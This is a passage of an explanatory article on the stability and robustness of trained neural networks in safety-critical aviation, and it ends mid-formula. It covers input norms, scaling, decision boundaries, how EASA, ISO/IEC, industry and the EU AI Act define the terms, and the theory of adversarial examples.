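# Stability and Robustness of Trained Neural Networks

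## What does it mean for a network's output to change when its input changes?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm alters the weights step by step until the function's outputs agree well enough with a set of examples. In safety-related work, the weights then stay fixed. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires applicants to confirm that the system cannot keep learning in service. The trained model that goes into operation is therefore a fixed function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x).

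Engineers want a trained network to be both stable and robust. A network is stable if its output changes little under the small input changes that occur in normal operation, such as sensor noise. It is robust if it still does its job in bad conditions, such as fog, data unlike its training data, or input that somebody has tampered with. Usage of these terms varies. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026), for example, uses "robustness" for the stability of predictions when inputs are noisy.

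### The trained model as a function

The simplest case is a network with one number as input and one as output. Levene and Harris trained such a network on 31 data points to predict the cancer death rate, in deaths per 100,000 people, from the calendar year. It has two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and about 2,200 weights, but the function it computes can be drawn as a single curve. A small change in the year raises or lowers the predicted rate. This kind of task is called regression. A stability requirement for it sets the largest input change it covers, δ, and the largest output change it allows, ε. Here δ is in years and ε is in deaths per 100,000 people.

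Other networks return a label from a fixed list, a task known as classification. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) use VerticalCAS, a system under development that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft. Its inputs are the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own (from −1,500 to 1,500 feet), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (each from −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute), the time left until they are closest (0 to 60 seconds) and the advisory already in force. Its output is an advisory, such as to climb or descend. This model will be the running example.

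An engineer also has to decide where f begins. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, distinguish the model itself from a larger unit that also contains the software that cleans and scales the sensor data and converts the model's output. A change of 30 feet at the sensor may be a change of 0.01 at the model's input. If a requirement gives δ without specifying where it is measured, its value is ambiguous by a factor of thousands in this example.

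### Measuring the size of a change

When a network has several inputs, we need to choose a norm to measure the size of a change. A norm is a rule that combines the changes in the individual inputs into a single number. The maximum norm (L∞) is the size of the largest single change. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one. The 2022 survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* also describes L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and L0, the number of inputs that changed.

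The choice of norm decides which changes count as small. If four inputs on a common scale all change by 0.01, the maximum norm of the change is 0.01 and the Euclidean norm is 0.02. If only one input changes, by 0.02, the Euclidean norm is still 0.02 but the maximum norm doubles to 0.02. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), a study of how to fool fraud detectors, describes how the Euclidean norm allows a very large change in a single input, while an attacker who keeps the maximum norm low spreads small changes over many inputs.

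The Euclidean norm can exceed the maximum norm by a factor of up to √n, where n is the number of inputs. That factor is 2 for four inputs and 28 for the 784 pixels of the handwritten digits on which Levene and Harris also tested a network. When every input has mean zero and unit variance, the typical length of the input vector is about √n (*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, 2026). The same Euclidean δ is therefore a smaller relative change for a model with more inputs. A δ of 0.5 is a quarter of the typical length for four inputs and less than 2 per cent of it for 784.

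For sensor error, the maximum norm is usually the natural choice. Each instrument has its own error limit, and together the limits define a box around the true reading. A Euclidean limit of the same size excludes the corners of the box, where every sensor's error is at its limit. Independent random noise seldom produces such errors, but sensors have other sources of error. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), on the mechanical testing of materials, also considers zero offsets, calibration drift and loss of precision. A fault shared by several instruments could push all their readings the same way.

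Neither norm makes sense on raw readings in mixed units. Suppose that, in the collision-avoidance model, the relative altitude changes by 30 feet, one vertical speed by 100 feet per minute and the time to closest approach by 1 second. The Euclidean norm of the raw numbers is about 104, nearly all of it from the vertical speed. If the vertical speed is in feet per second instead, the norm of the same change is about 30, nearly all of it from the altitude. *Normalized Online Learning* (2014) illustrates that the choice of unit is arbitrary with the example of a house whose land may be recorded in acres or in square feet.

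The remedy is to scale each input first. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range:

x′ = (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Standardisation subtracts the mean μ and divides by the standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

EASA gives both formulas, though their purpose there is to keep training well behaved. *CaFA* (2025), on attacks against models for tabular data, argues for a standardised distance because table columns have different ranges. With the VerticalCAS ranges, a min-max change of 0.01 corresponds to 30 feet of altitude, 64 feet per minute of vertical speed or 0.6 seconds.

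Standardisation sets the unit of change for each input by how much that input varies in the data. Levene and Harris apply the same principle when they add random noise in proportion to each input's standard deviation. *The power of dynamic causality in observer-based design for soft sensor applications* (2025) also applies it, to soft sensors, which estimate a quantity from other measurements. Its test changes work best between a thousandth and a hundredth of a standard deviation, because larger ones can drive the system out of its normal regime and smaller ones are affected by the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

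Scaling makes the inputs comparable in size but doesn't account for how accurate each sensor is. If an altimeter is accurate to 25 feet and a vertical-speed reading only to 300 feet per minute, those errors are 0.008 and 0.047 on the min-max scale, so a common δ of 0.01 would cover all of the altimeter's error but only about a fifth of the vertical-speed error. Dividing each change by that sensor's expected error avoids this, because a maximum norm of at most 1 then means that every change is within its sensor's expected error.

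Some inputs cannot change by a small amount. For example, the advisory already in force is a category, and replacing "climb" with "descend" describes a different situation rather than a noisy version of the same one. Levene and Harris therefore add no noise to categorical inputs, and they round whole-number inputs after adding noise.

### Why a label flips while the scores slide

The same norms measure a change in the output if the output is a number or a list of numbers. If the output is a label, such as "climb" or "descend", the norms don't apply, and we can only check whether the label changed.

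A typical classifier computes a score for each possible label, often as probabilities that add up to 1, and the software reports the label with the highest score. The network that Levene and Harris used for handwritten digits returns ten such probabilities. Each layer of a network like this adds up weighted inputs and passes the sums through a simple continuous function, so the scores change continuously with the input. The reported label, however, changes abruptly when a different score becomes the highest.

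A network's label can change when its scores barely move, and stay the same when they move a lot. If the scores for "climb" and "descend" go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each has moved by only 0.02, but the advisory has reversed. If they instead go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40, each has moved by 0.35, but the advisory is still "climb". Someone who looks only at the label would see a dramatic failure in the first case and miss the larger change in the second.

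The gap between the highest score and the runner-up protects a label from changing. If the gap is g and every score moves by less than g/2, the label cannot change, because the highest score's fall and any other score's rise add up to less than g. Similarly, in the draft machine-learning handbook from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS, 2023), which writes standards for space projects, a classification survives an uncertain input as long as the resulting uncertainty in the output does not cross the boundary between classes. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used a verification program to find how far the input to a fault detector meant to run aboard satellites can move before the output becomes unstable.

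Where the two highest scores are equal, the gap between them is zero, and no δ is small enough to guarantee that the label stays the same. A model with continuous scores must have such points if it assigns more than one label over a connected range of inputs, so it cannot keep its label constant around every input. A robustness requirement can instead apply to the scores, or exclude inputs near the decision boundary. Whether a label change at the boundary is an error depends on the process that generated the data, which may itself change abruptly there.

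### The operating domain and the kinds of input

How much change to expect in normal operation depends on what counts as normal. The operating domain, which aviation documents call the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions for which engineers design a model. EASA's definition covers the range of each operating parameter, the distribution of values within it and the dependencies between parameters. For VerticalCAS, Stefani and colleagues take the input ranges given above as the domain. They also use the geometry of an encounter to derive a dependency between altitude and time remaining. An aircraft anywhere in the altitude range may still become a threat with a minute to go, but only one at nearly the same altitude can with a few seconds left.

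Within and around the domain, engineers sort inputs into kinds. The examples below are encounters that the collision-avoidance model might meet.

| Kind of input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, with nothing unusual about it | The other aircraft is 600 feet above, both are nearly level, 35 seconds remain |
| Edge case | One parameter has a rare or extreme value | The same encounter, but the other aircraft climbs at 3,200 feet per minute |
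| Corner case | Several parameters have such values together | One aircraft climbs and the other descends, both at 3,200 feet per minute |
| Singular point | The function is undefined there, or has a jump or a kink | Both aircraft fly level at the same altitude, and climbing is as good as descending |
| Out-of-distribution input | It comes from a different distribution than the training data | Encounters with a new type of drone that flies unlike any aircraft in the training data |
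| Adversarial input | Somebody has altered it to cause a wrong output | A forged altitude report, shifted just enough to change the advisory |

The phrase "rare or extreme" in the table combines two conflicting definitions. EASA defines edge and corner cases by rarity, whereas Kaakai and colleagues place edge cases on the boundary of the domain, where a parameter takes its largest or smallest valid value. The two definitions often cover the same cases, but a time to closest approach of 0 seconds is extreme without being rare, since it occurs whenever an encounter runs its course. A test plan based on rarity could miss it. Some corner cases cannot occur in practice. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off model whose ranges permit an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, an altitude at which there are no runways.

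Whether an input is nominal or an edge case also depends on whether the domain is the model's or the surrounding unit's. In the same take-off example, the unit covers altitudes down to 1,300 feet below sea level, but the model stops at sea level because there were too few data for lower airfields. An aircraft at sea level and Mach 0.1 is therefore an edge case for the model but nominal for the unit.

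An input can be out of distribution without leaving the domain. The take-off domain specifies only altitude and Mach number, so take-offs in warmer air than the training data contained fall within it, and the model may still respond wrongly to them. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelties and trace them to a parameter missing from the description of the domain. Data errors can also look normal. In another of their examples, a scaling mistake turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, which falls among the nominal values. An adversarial input is one that somebody changed to produce a particular effect, and its values may be ordinary too.

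### Other properties called stability

Engineers also use the word "stability" for properties that have little to do with how a trained model responds to a changed input. EASA, for example, also defines the stability of a learning algorithm, which concerns whether training would have produced much the same model if a few data points, labels or random starting weights had been different. A team checks this by training several times and comparing the resulting models, whereas it checks the stability of a trained model by comparing that one model's outputs for two inputs. Neither kind of stability implies the other. An algorithm that returned the same steep step function whatever the data would be perfectly stable, but its model's output would still jump when the input crossed the step.

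Computers round numbers, and a calculation is numerically stable if the rounding errors stay small instead of growing from step to step. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that a trained model is closely tied to the hardware and software on which it runs, and that parallel processing with rounded numbers can make even repeated runs differ. When engineers move a model to an onboard computer, they can require the outputs of the old and new versions to differ by less than ε on every input. Stability similarly limits how much outputs differ, but between different inputs to the same model.

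Control engineers use "stable" in a different sense, for a loop that settles down after a disturbance instead of swinging ever further away. In a control loop, the model's output affects its next input. For example, when a pilot follows an advisory to climb, the climb changes the altitude and vertical speed that the model receives next. The ECSS draft treats a network in a closed loop as a separate verification problem from changed inputs, and the final handbook, ECSS (2024), has separate figures for the two. A model whose output never changes would satisfy any tolerance ε, but it could not keep upright an aircraft that needs constant correction. A loop can also be stable when the controller's output jumps, as when a thermostat switches between on and off and keeps a room within a degree or so of its setting.

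## How do regulators and standards separate stability from robustness?

Aviation has the clearest official distinction between stability and robustness. The second issue of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) gives applicants seeking approval for a machine-learning system one numbered objective for stability and another for robustness. Other regulators and standards bodies define the distinction differently or do not make it. The same test result can therefore count as evidence of stability under one document and of robustness or sensitivity under another.

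### Two objectives for a trained model

Before training, EASA asks the applicant to state its metrics and acceptable levels for stability and robustness (objective LM-02, where LM stands for learning management). EASA prescribes no numbers because acceptable levels depend on the use, but it requires the input changes in a stability test to represent the operating domain. The applicant later verifies the stability of the learning algorithm under LM-11 and verifies the trained model under LM-12 and LM-13.

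LM-12 requires the applicant to verify the model's stability over the whole operating domain. The test cases are based on input changes the applicant expects in operation, such as sensor noise, which is EASA's example. They must include nominal inputs, singular points, edge cases and corner cases. For the collision-avoidance model, an engineer could take an encounter from the middle of the domain, shift the altitude by as much as the altimeter may be off, and compare the scores before and after. The engineer would then repeat this for encounters in which one aircraft climbs at 3,200 feet per minute.

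LM-13 requires the applicant to verify robustness in adverse conditions. Some test cases lie inside the operating domain, such as snow or fog for a camera-based system. EASA also includes out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs. The adversarial cases need not follow from any written requirement, as long as they might disrupt the model's expected behaviour.

A stability test compares the model's output with its own output for a nearby input, so nobody needs to know the right answer. A robustness test compares the output with the required performance, which presupposes a right answer. The position of an input in the domain does not show which property a test examines, because singular points, edge cases and corner cases appear under both objectives. Suppose one aircraft climbs and the other descends, both at full speed, and the model wrongly advises "climb" in every such encounter. The model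 is stable there but not at all robust. Another model may give the right advisory in 99 of 100 such encounters, enough to meet a requirement of 95 per cent, and still reverse its advisory in one of them when the altitude reading changes by ten feet.

EASA's glossary defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions". It divides robustness into generalisation, which means good performance on unseen data from the same distribution as the training data, and robustness in adverse conditions. Stability of the model falls outside both categories and has its own entry, which centres on a formula.

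### Why the formula needs fixed numbers

EASA describes a stable model as one that keeps its input-output relations under small perturbations:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε, where x, x′ ∈ X and δ, ε > 0

The arrow means "implies", X is the set of inputs, and the bars stand for a norm, which EASA leaves open. The formula's meaning also depends on where δ and ε come from, which the formula alone does not specify.

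If the formula requires only that some δ and some ε exist, almost any model satisfies it. A classifier's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so none can change by more than 1. In the maximum norm, ε = 2 therefore works with any δ, however erratic the model.

A mathematician would more likely read the formula as "for every ε there is a δ". That is the definition of uniform continuity, which is ordinary continuity with a single δ that serves for the whole of X. Every standard ReLU network has this property. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its output never changes by more than its input does. The other steps in such a network multiply values by fixed weights and add them up, which can enlarge a change only by a limited factor. A finite chain of these steps therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant L:

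‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖

For any ε, δ = ε/L satisfies the formula, so an applicant could "prove" any ReLU network stable without looking at its weights.

A network with two ReLU units shows how little that proof is worth:

f(x) = ReLU(10,000x − 5,000) − ReLU(10,000x − 5,001)

The output is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 1 by x = 0.5001 and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 10,000. If x is relative altitude, min-max scaled over a 3,000-foot range, the whole rise happens within 0.3 feet. For ε = 0.01, the formula holds with δ = 0.000001, which is 0.003 feet, or about a millimetre. If δ is instead fixed at, say, 25 feet and ε at 0.01, the formula fails for the same network, because two altitude readings a foot apart can give 0 and 1.

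The continuity reading does not separate good networks from bad ones, whether f stands for the scores or the reported label. Every ReLU network that returns scores would pass because its scores are continuous, and every classifier that returns labels and has a decision boundary would fail because no δ keeps the label constant there.

Objective LM-02 ties the formula's δ to the operating domain and requires the applicant to state an acceptable level, ε. Objective LM-12 extends the requirement over the whole domain. MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project that Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis carried out for EASA, concludes that engineers can so far verify most stability and robustness properties only locally, around particular inputs. The exceptions are models with few inputs, so engineers may be able to verify a small collision-avoidance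 network over its whole domain, but not a network that processes camera images.

EASA also uses δ and ε in LM-04, its objective on generalisation, but with different meanings. There ε limits the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation, and δ is the probability that the gap exceeds ε, rather than a distance as in a stability requirement.

### ISO and IEC put stability under robustness

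The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025). Both use "robustness" as an umbrella term. The draft defines it as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and stability is one of four properties under it. The others are sensitivity, relevance (how strongly each input influences the output) and reachability (whether a system that the network steers can get into a given set of states).

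According to the MLEAP Consortium, EASA and ISO/IEC define robustness over different conditions. EASA uses "robustness" for adverse inputs and "stability" for regular ones, while ISO and IEC define robustness for any condition, which covers both.

The meaning of "stability" also varies between documents. In the draft of part 3, ISO/IEC define it as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". If the output may change within a limit, they call the property sensitivity. EASA's formula is thus close to the ISO/IEC definition of sensitivity, and ISO/IEC stability is the special case in which the permitted change is zero. Requiring zero change makes sense for a label but rarely for the output of a regression model. The curve that predicts cancer death rates from the calendar year would have to be flat to be stable in this sense, so an engineer would have to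 ask for limited sensitivity instead.

This boundary is less clear in Part 2. One of ISO/IEC's examples of a stability question is "is the variation under this threshold?", which seems to allow some change. A note to the definition of sensitivity also appears to contain a mistake. According to the note, a more sensitive network is "less likely to change its outputs" when input changes are informative, though the definition equates sensitivity with more variation. In the 2022 draft of the same standard, by contrast, stability meant not responding to a change that is noise, and sensitivity meant responding to a change that is informative. Under those definitions, a good model needs both, and the engineer has to decide which input changes are noise and which are informative.

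ISO and IEC also say that stability requirements should be used only where the expected behaviour has some regularity over the domain. The 2022 draft advises against them for chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, except to compare networks with each other. Part 2 separates local properties from global ones. A local property concerns inputs close to one sample, for example that the network still recognises a car when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. A global property holds for all possible inputs. ISO/IEC name collision avoidance as a field where engineers can specify global properties, because each input has a meaning and a range of valid values.

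ISO/IEC's draft of part 3 divides robustness mainly by whether inputs fall inside the intended domain. Its example is a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Background speech, a poor microphone and rare loanwords test in-domain robustness, while Austrian German tests out-of-distribution robustness. The draft classes adversarial inputs as in-domain, whereas EASA groups them with out-of-distribution inputs as adverse conditions.

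EASA and ISO/IEC also use different reference points for "out of distribution". EASA measures the difference from the training data, and ISO/IEC from the intended domain. For ISO/IEC, a change in proportions alone can count as out of distribution. For example, if the domain contains equal numbers of male and female speakers and 80 per cent of the actual users are men, any change in performance is a robustness concern. Yet the ISO/IEC draft's clause on in-domain robustness also contains a paragraph on distribution shift, which uses the training data as its reference point. An input from a part of the domain that the training data missed could count as either in-domain or out of distribution.

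### Generalisation, stability and robustness as three properties

A third arrangement comes from the aviation industry. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, outlined the process in a draft industry standard and sorted a network's possible unintended behaviours into three categories. Generalisation is the response to inputs inside the operating domain but between the training points. Stability is the response to small disturbances around the training points, and Cofer links it to adversarial inputs. Robustness is the response to inputs near the boundary of the domain, which he compares with the abnormal inputs engineers already use to test conventional aircraft software.

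Cofer's scheme separates generalisation from robustness, whereas EASA's places it under robustness. Cofer's also puts adversarial inputs closer to stability and defines robustness more narrowly, excluding anything far outside the domain. For stability, Cofer considers disturbances around training points, while LM-12 covers the whole domain. A network could behave smoothly near all its training data and still have a steep step in a gap between training points. LM-12 would cover that step, but Cofer's scheme would treat it as a matter of generalisation.

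According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the United States' Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has described six characteristics that applicants will have to address. They include precision, expected error, data completeness and sensitivity, but not stability or robustness. The FAA defines sensitivity as the change in the output with respect to a change in the input, which is the quantity that EASA's ε limits.

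### The European AI Act and its critics

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that judge people's creditworthiness, to be robust. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the wording of Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance in those respects throughout a system's lifecycle. The article's fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Its fifth paragraph covers resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including by using adversarial examples.

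Nolte and colleagues conclude that robustness means protection against unintentional disturbances, while cybersecurity means protection against deliberate ones. They show that this division came late, since the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds counted resistance to attack as part of technical robustness. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its reasons but are not binding, still does. The division also fits poorly with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, which covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones.

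The Act does not define robustness or set any metric or threshold. Nolte and colleagues add that it does not define "consistent" performance, and that a model may look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider who follows these standards is presumed to comply.

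In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that general standards will not close the gap, because robustness is not a fixed property of a system. They start from a common rough definition of robustness, that small changes in the input cause small changes in the output, which is what EASA means by stability. They ask which changes, which output and how small. They propose splitting every robustness claim into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

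"Of what" refers to the aspect of performance that has to hold up and how much it may drop. A filter that selects videos for children should above all let nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks harmless videos. A system that detects shoplifters may raise some false alarms if it misses few thieves. "To what" refers to the changes the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies in which similar networks classified medical images. In one, on kidney cancer, the researchers tested against six adversarial attacks at three strengths each. In the other, on tuberculosis, they trained a network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies measured the same kind of score before and after the change, but a good result in one would be almost no evidence that a network could withstand the change tested in the other.

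Answering the two questions means giving ε and δ in a wider sense, which LM-02 already requires of EASA's applicants. An engineer could write a requirement that no score of the collision-avoidance model may change by more than 0.05 when the altitude reading changes by up to 25 feet, anywhere in the domain. This requirement means the same whether a reader calls it stability, sensitivity or robustness. However, the questions do not establish which numbers are safe. For that, Tamponi and colleagues want standards for each field of application, with a list of relevant input changes, and a public collection of good practice that providers can update. The Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few requirements for all sectors, with additions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues reply that the Commission's own request to the standards bodies provides for specifications by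 domain.

The table applies the four schemes to four inputs.

| Input | EASA | ISO/IEC | Cofer | AI Act, as Nolte and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Stability (LM-12) | In-domain robustness: stability if the output must not change, sensitivity if it may change within a limit | Stability | Robustness |
| Fog | Robustness in adverse conditions (LM-13) | In-domain robustness, if the domain includes fog | Robustness if fog is near the domain's boundary, otherwise generalisation | Robustness |
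| Unseen sensor type | Robustness, as an out-of-distribution case (LM-13) | Out-of-distribution robustness, or distribution shift if the domain includes the sensor | Generalisation if the domain includes the sensor, otherwise no heading | Robustness |
| Adversarial input | Robustness, as an adversarial case (LM-13) | In-domain robustness | Related to stability | Cybersecurity |

Cofer doesn't mention fog or new sensors, so those entries follow from his definitions. The closest example Nolte and colleagues give for the Act is a hospital's new X-ray machine, which changes the format or look of the images. The schemes come closest to agreeing on fog and differ most on adversarial inputs, which are small changes, like noise, but chosen for their effect.

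### Where the standards stand

Most of these definitions are still provisional. EASA's second issue remains guidance, not law, and EASA has put a proposed third issue out for a ten-week consultation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the third issue appeared in June 2026 and extends the guidance to more techniques and more autonomous systems. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still called it "proposed".

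Binding aviation rules are further off. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had made the proposal in November 2025, closed public comments in March 2026 and not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply these general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

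The industry standard whose draft process Cofer outlined is now numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint working group of EUROCAE and SAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is responsible for it. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the date for the first release, which would cover only assurance levels C and D, the two less critical of the four levels, because the group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. They also reported that EASA was worried about the timetable, and the FAA about an emphasis on the development process at the expense of tests on the finished product. Kirov's *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, the summary of a keynote for a 2026 conference, still described the standard as under development. Neither source confirms whether it was released on time.

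The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 dated 8 December 2025 defines stability as unchanged output, but this definition is not final because drafts at that stage are circulated for comment and may change. The draft requires an organisation to document the intended domain, the kind of robustness it will assess and, where the test method needs it, the expected response to each change. This partly answers the questions "of what" and "to what". The organisation still sets its own thresholds, as Tamponi and colleagues had feared a month earlier when they doubted that part 3 could give enough detail for every context.

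The harmonised European standards were originally due on 30 April 2025. In November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues reported that the standards bodies expected to finish by early 2026, with 25 pieces of work in progress and 15 published. By then Europe had adopted only one international document on robustness, part 1 of the 24029 series, which is a general overview of assessment methods. Part 2, which defines stability and sensitivity, was not yet a European standard.

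## Is an adversarial input a failure of stability or of robustness?

An adversarial input can be a failure of stability or of robustness, and is often a failure of both. The answer depends on how the change arises and on whether the system has to expect it. Noise arises by chance, whereas someone searches for an adversarial change, and only some systems have to expect such a search in operation. The size of the change does not settle the question, because many adversarial changes are smaller than ordinary sensor noise.

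### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that would produce a different label. In every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that did this for every image they tried.

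"Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports tests on a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units each. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a larger standard deviation, 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4 per cent of the images. Adversarial changes built for a simple linear classifier, with an average size of 0.1, also made the 200-unit network misclassify 27 per cent of the images, so an attacker may not need access to the network under attack.

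Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial inputs as a finding about "stability" and wrote a few lines later that they would expect a good network to be "robust" to small changes in its input. Later papers have also used both words.

### Why a search does more than chance

The explanation that researchers first tried was that networks are too nonlinear or fit their training data too closely. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear score is enough to show the effect. Take

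s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where every weight is either +a or −a, and let each input move by at most δ.

To raise the score as far as possible, an attacker adds δ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts δ from every input with a negative weight. Each input then contributes δa, and the contributions add up:

worst-case shift = δan

If a coin toss decides the direction of each move instead, each input contributes +δa or −δa with equal probability, and most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero. Each contribution has a variance of δ²a², the variances of independent contributions add up to nδ²a², and the typical shift is the square root of that:

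typical random shift = δa√n

The worst case is therefore √n times the typical random shift. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and a = 0.01, the worst case moves the score by 1 and random signs move it by about 0.01, a ratio of 100. If the label changes when the score moves by 0.5, the worst case moves the score twice as far as needed, while a random shift would have to be 50 times its typical size to change the label. Yet both input changes have the same maximum norm (δ) and the same Euclidean norm (δ√n).

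If the weights differ in size, the worst-case shift is δ times the sum of their absolute values, and the typical random shift is δ times the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of the worst-case shift to the typical one lies between 1 and √n.

The collision-avoidance model has only four numerical inputs, so the ratio is at most 2 wherever its scores are close to linear. Random signs also match the worst pattern with probability 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a model with 10,000 inputs. Noise in ordinary service will therefore produce nearly the worst case, and an engineer who tests with random noise will soon find it.

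Real networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a similar result for any classifier whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. If the shortest path to the boundary has length r, a change in a random direction has to be about r√n long to reach it, or about 400r for photographs. If an attacker can search within m randomly chosen directions out of n, the required length falls to about r√(n/m). An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the directions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one. On four image networks, the measured lengths were on average between 0 and 10 per cent above this prediction.

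### When the same input fails both requirements

EASA's stability formula applies to every x′ within δ of x, however x′ was produced. If a camera's noise can change each pixel by up to 0.01, and a search finds a pattern of such changes that flips the label, the resulting input violates a stability requirement with δ = 0.01, even though noise would almost never produce it. It is also a failure of robustness, because EASA tells applicants to test adversarial inputs under robustness. An adversarial input further than δ from the original is a failure of robustness only.

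Whether someone searched for a change doesn't determine whether engineers should expect it. Calibration drift can push many readings in the same direction, so it can come much closer to the worst case than independent noise does, even without an attacker. A fraud detector faces people who search for its weak points every day, so adversarial inputs are part of its normal operation.

### Do noise errors and adversarial errors have the same cause?

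Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that adversarial examples are what one should expect from any classifier that makes some errors on noisy inputs. Their starting point is a linear classifier and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the decision boundary matters, and that part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the boundary is at distance d, noise causes an error whenever this number exceeds d. An error rate μ therefore fixes the distance:

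d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and for μ = 1 per cent it is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1 per cent thus implies an error at distance 0.23 from the original image. The small colour images in CIFAR-10 have n = 3,072 input values, so a typical noisy copy lies at distance σ√n = 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far away as the nearest error.

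Ford and colleagues then tested whether neural networks behave in the same way. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1 per cent of noisy copies were misclassified, and searched for the nearest error. They did this for networks with ordinary training, networks trained on noisy images, and one network with adversarial training, in which a search alters the training images so that the network learns from the hardest versions. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the linear model's prediction, but some errors were nearer than predicted and others farther. For a photograph of a panda, the linear model predicted an error at distance 0.246. One search found an error at 0.189, and another, which could aim for any wrong label, found one at 0.024.

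They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to every classifier. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of all noisy copies of an image lie within a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This proves that noisy images have adversarial examples nearby, but the evidence that the clean image does too is experimental.

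Training results also supported a link between vulnerability to attacks and errors in noise. Training on noise and adversarial training each improved accuracy both under attack and in noise, and several published defences that had failed to stop attacks did not help with noise either. The link has limits, though. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits withstood small attacks better but did no better in noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

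Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, came to a conclusion that sounds opposed to this one. They call a classifier "probabilistically stable" if random noise hardly ever changes its label, and show that the same classifier can be "deterministically unstable", with a tiny harmful change near almost every input. For a flat boundary at distance r and random changes drawn from a ball of radius R, they prove that the probability of an error is at most

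½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

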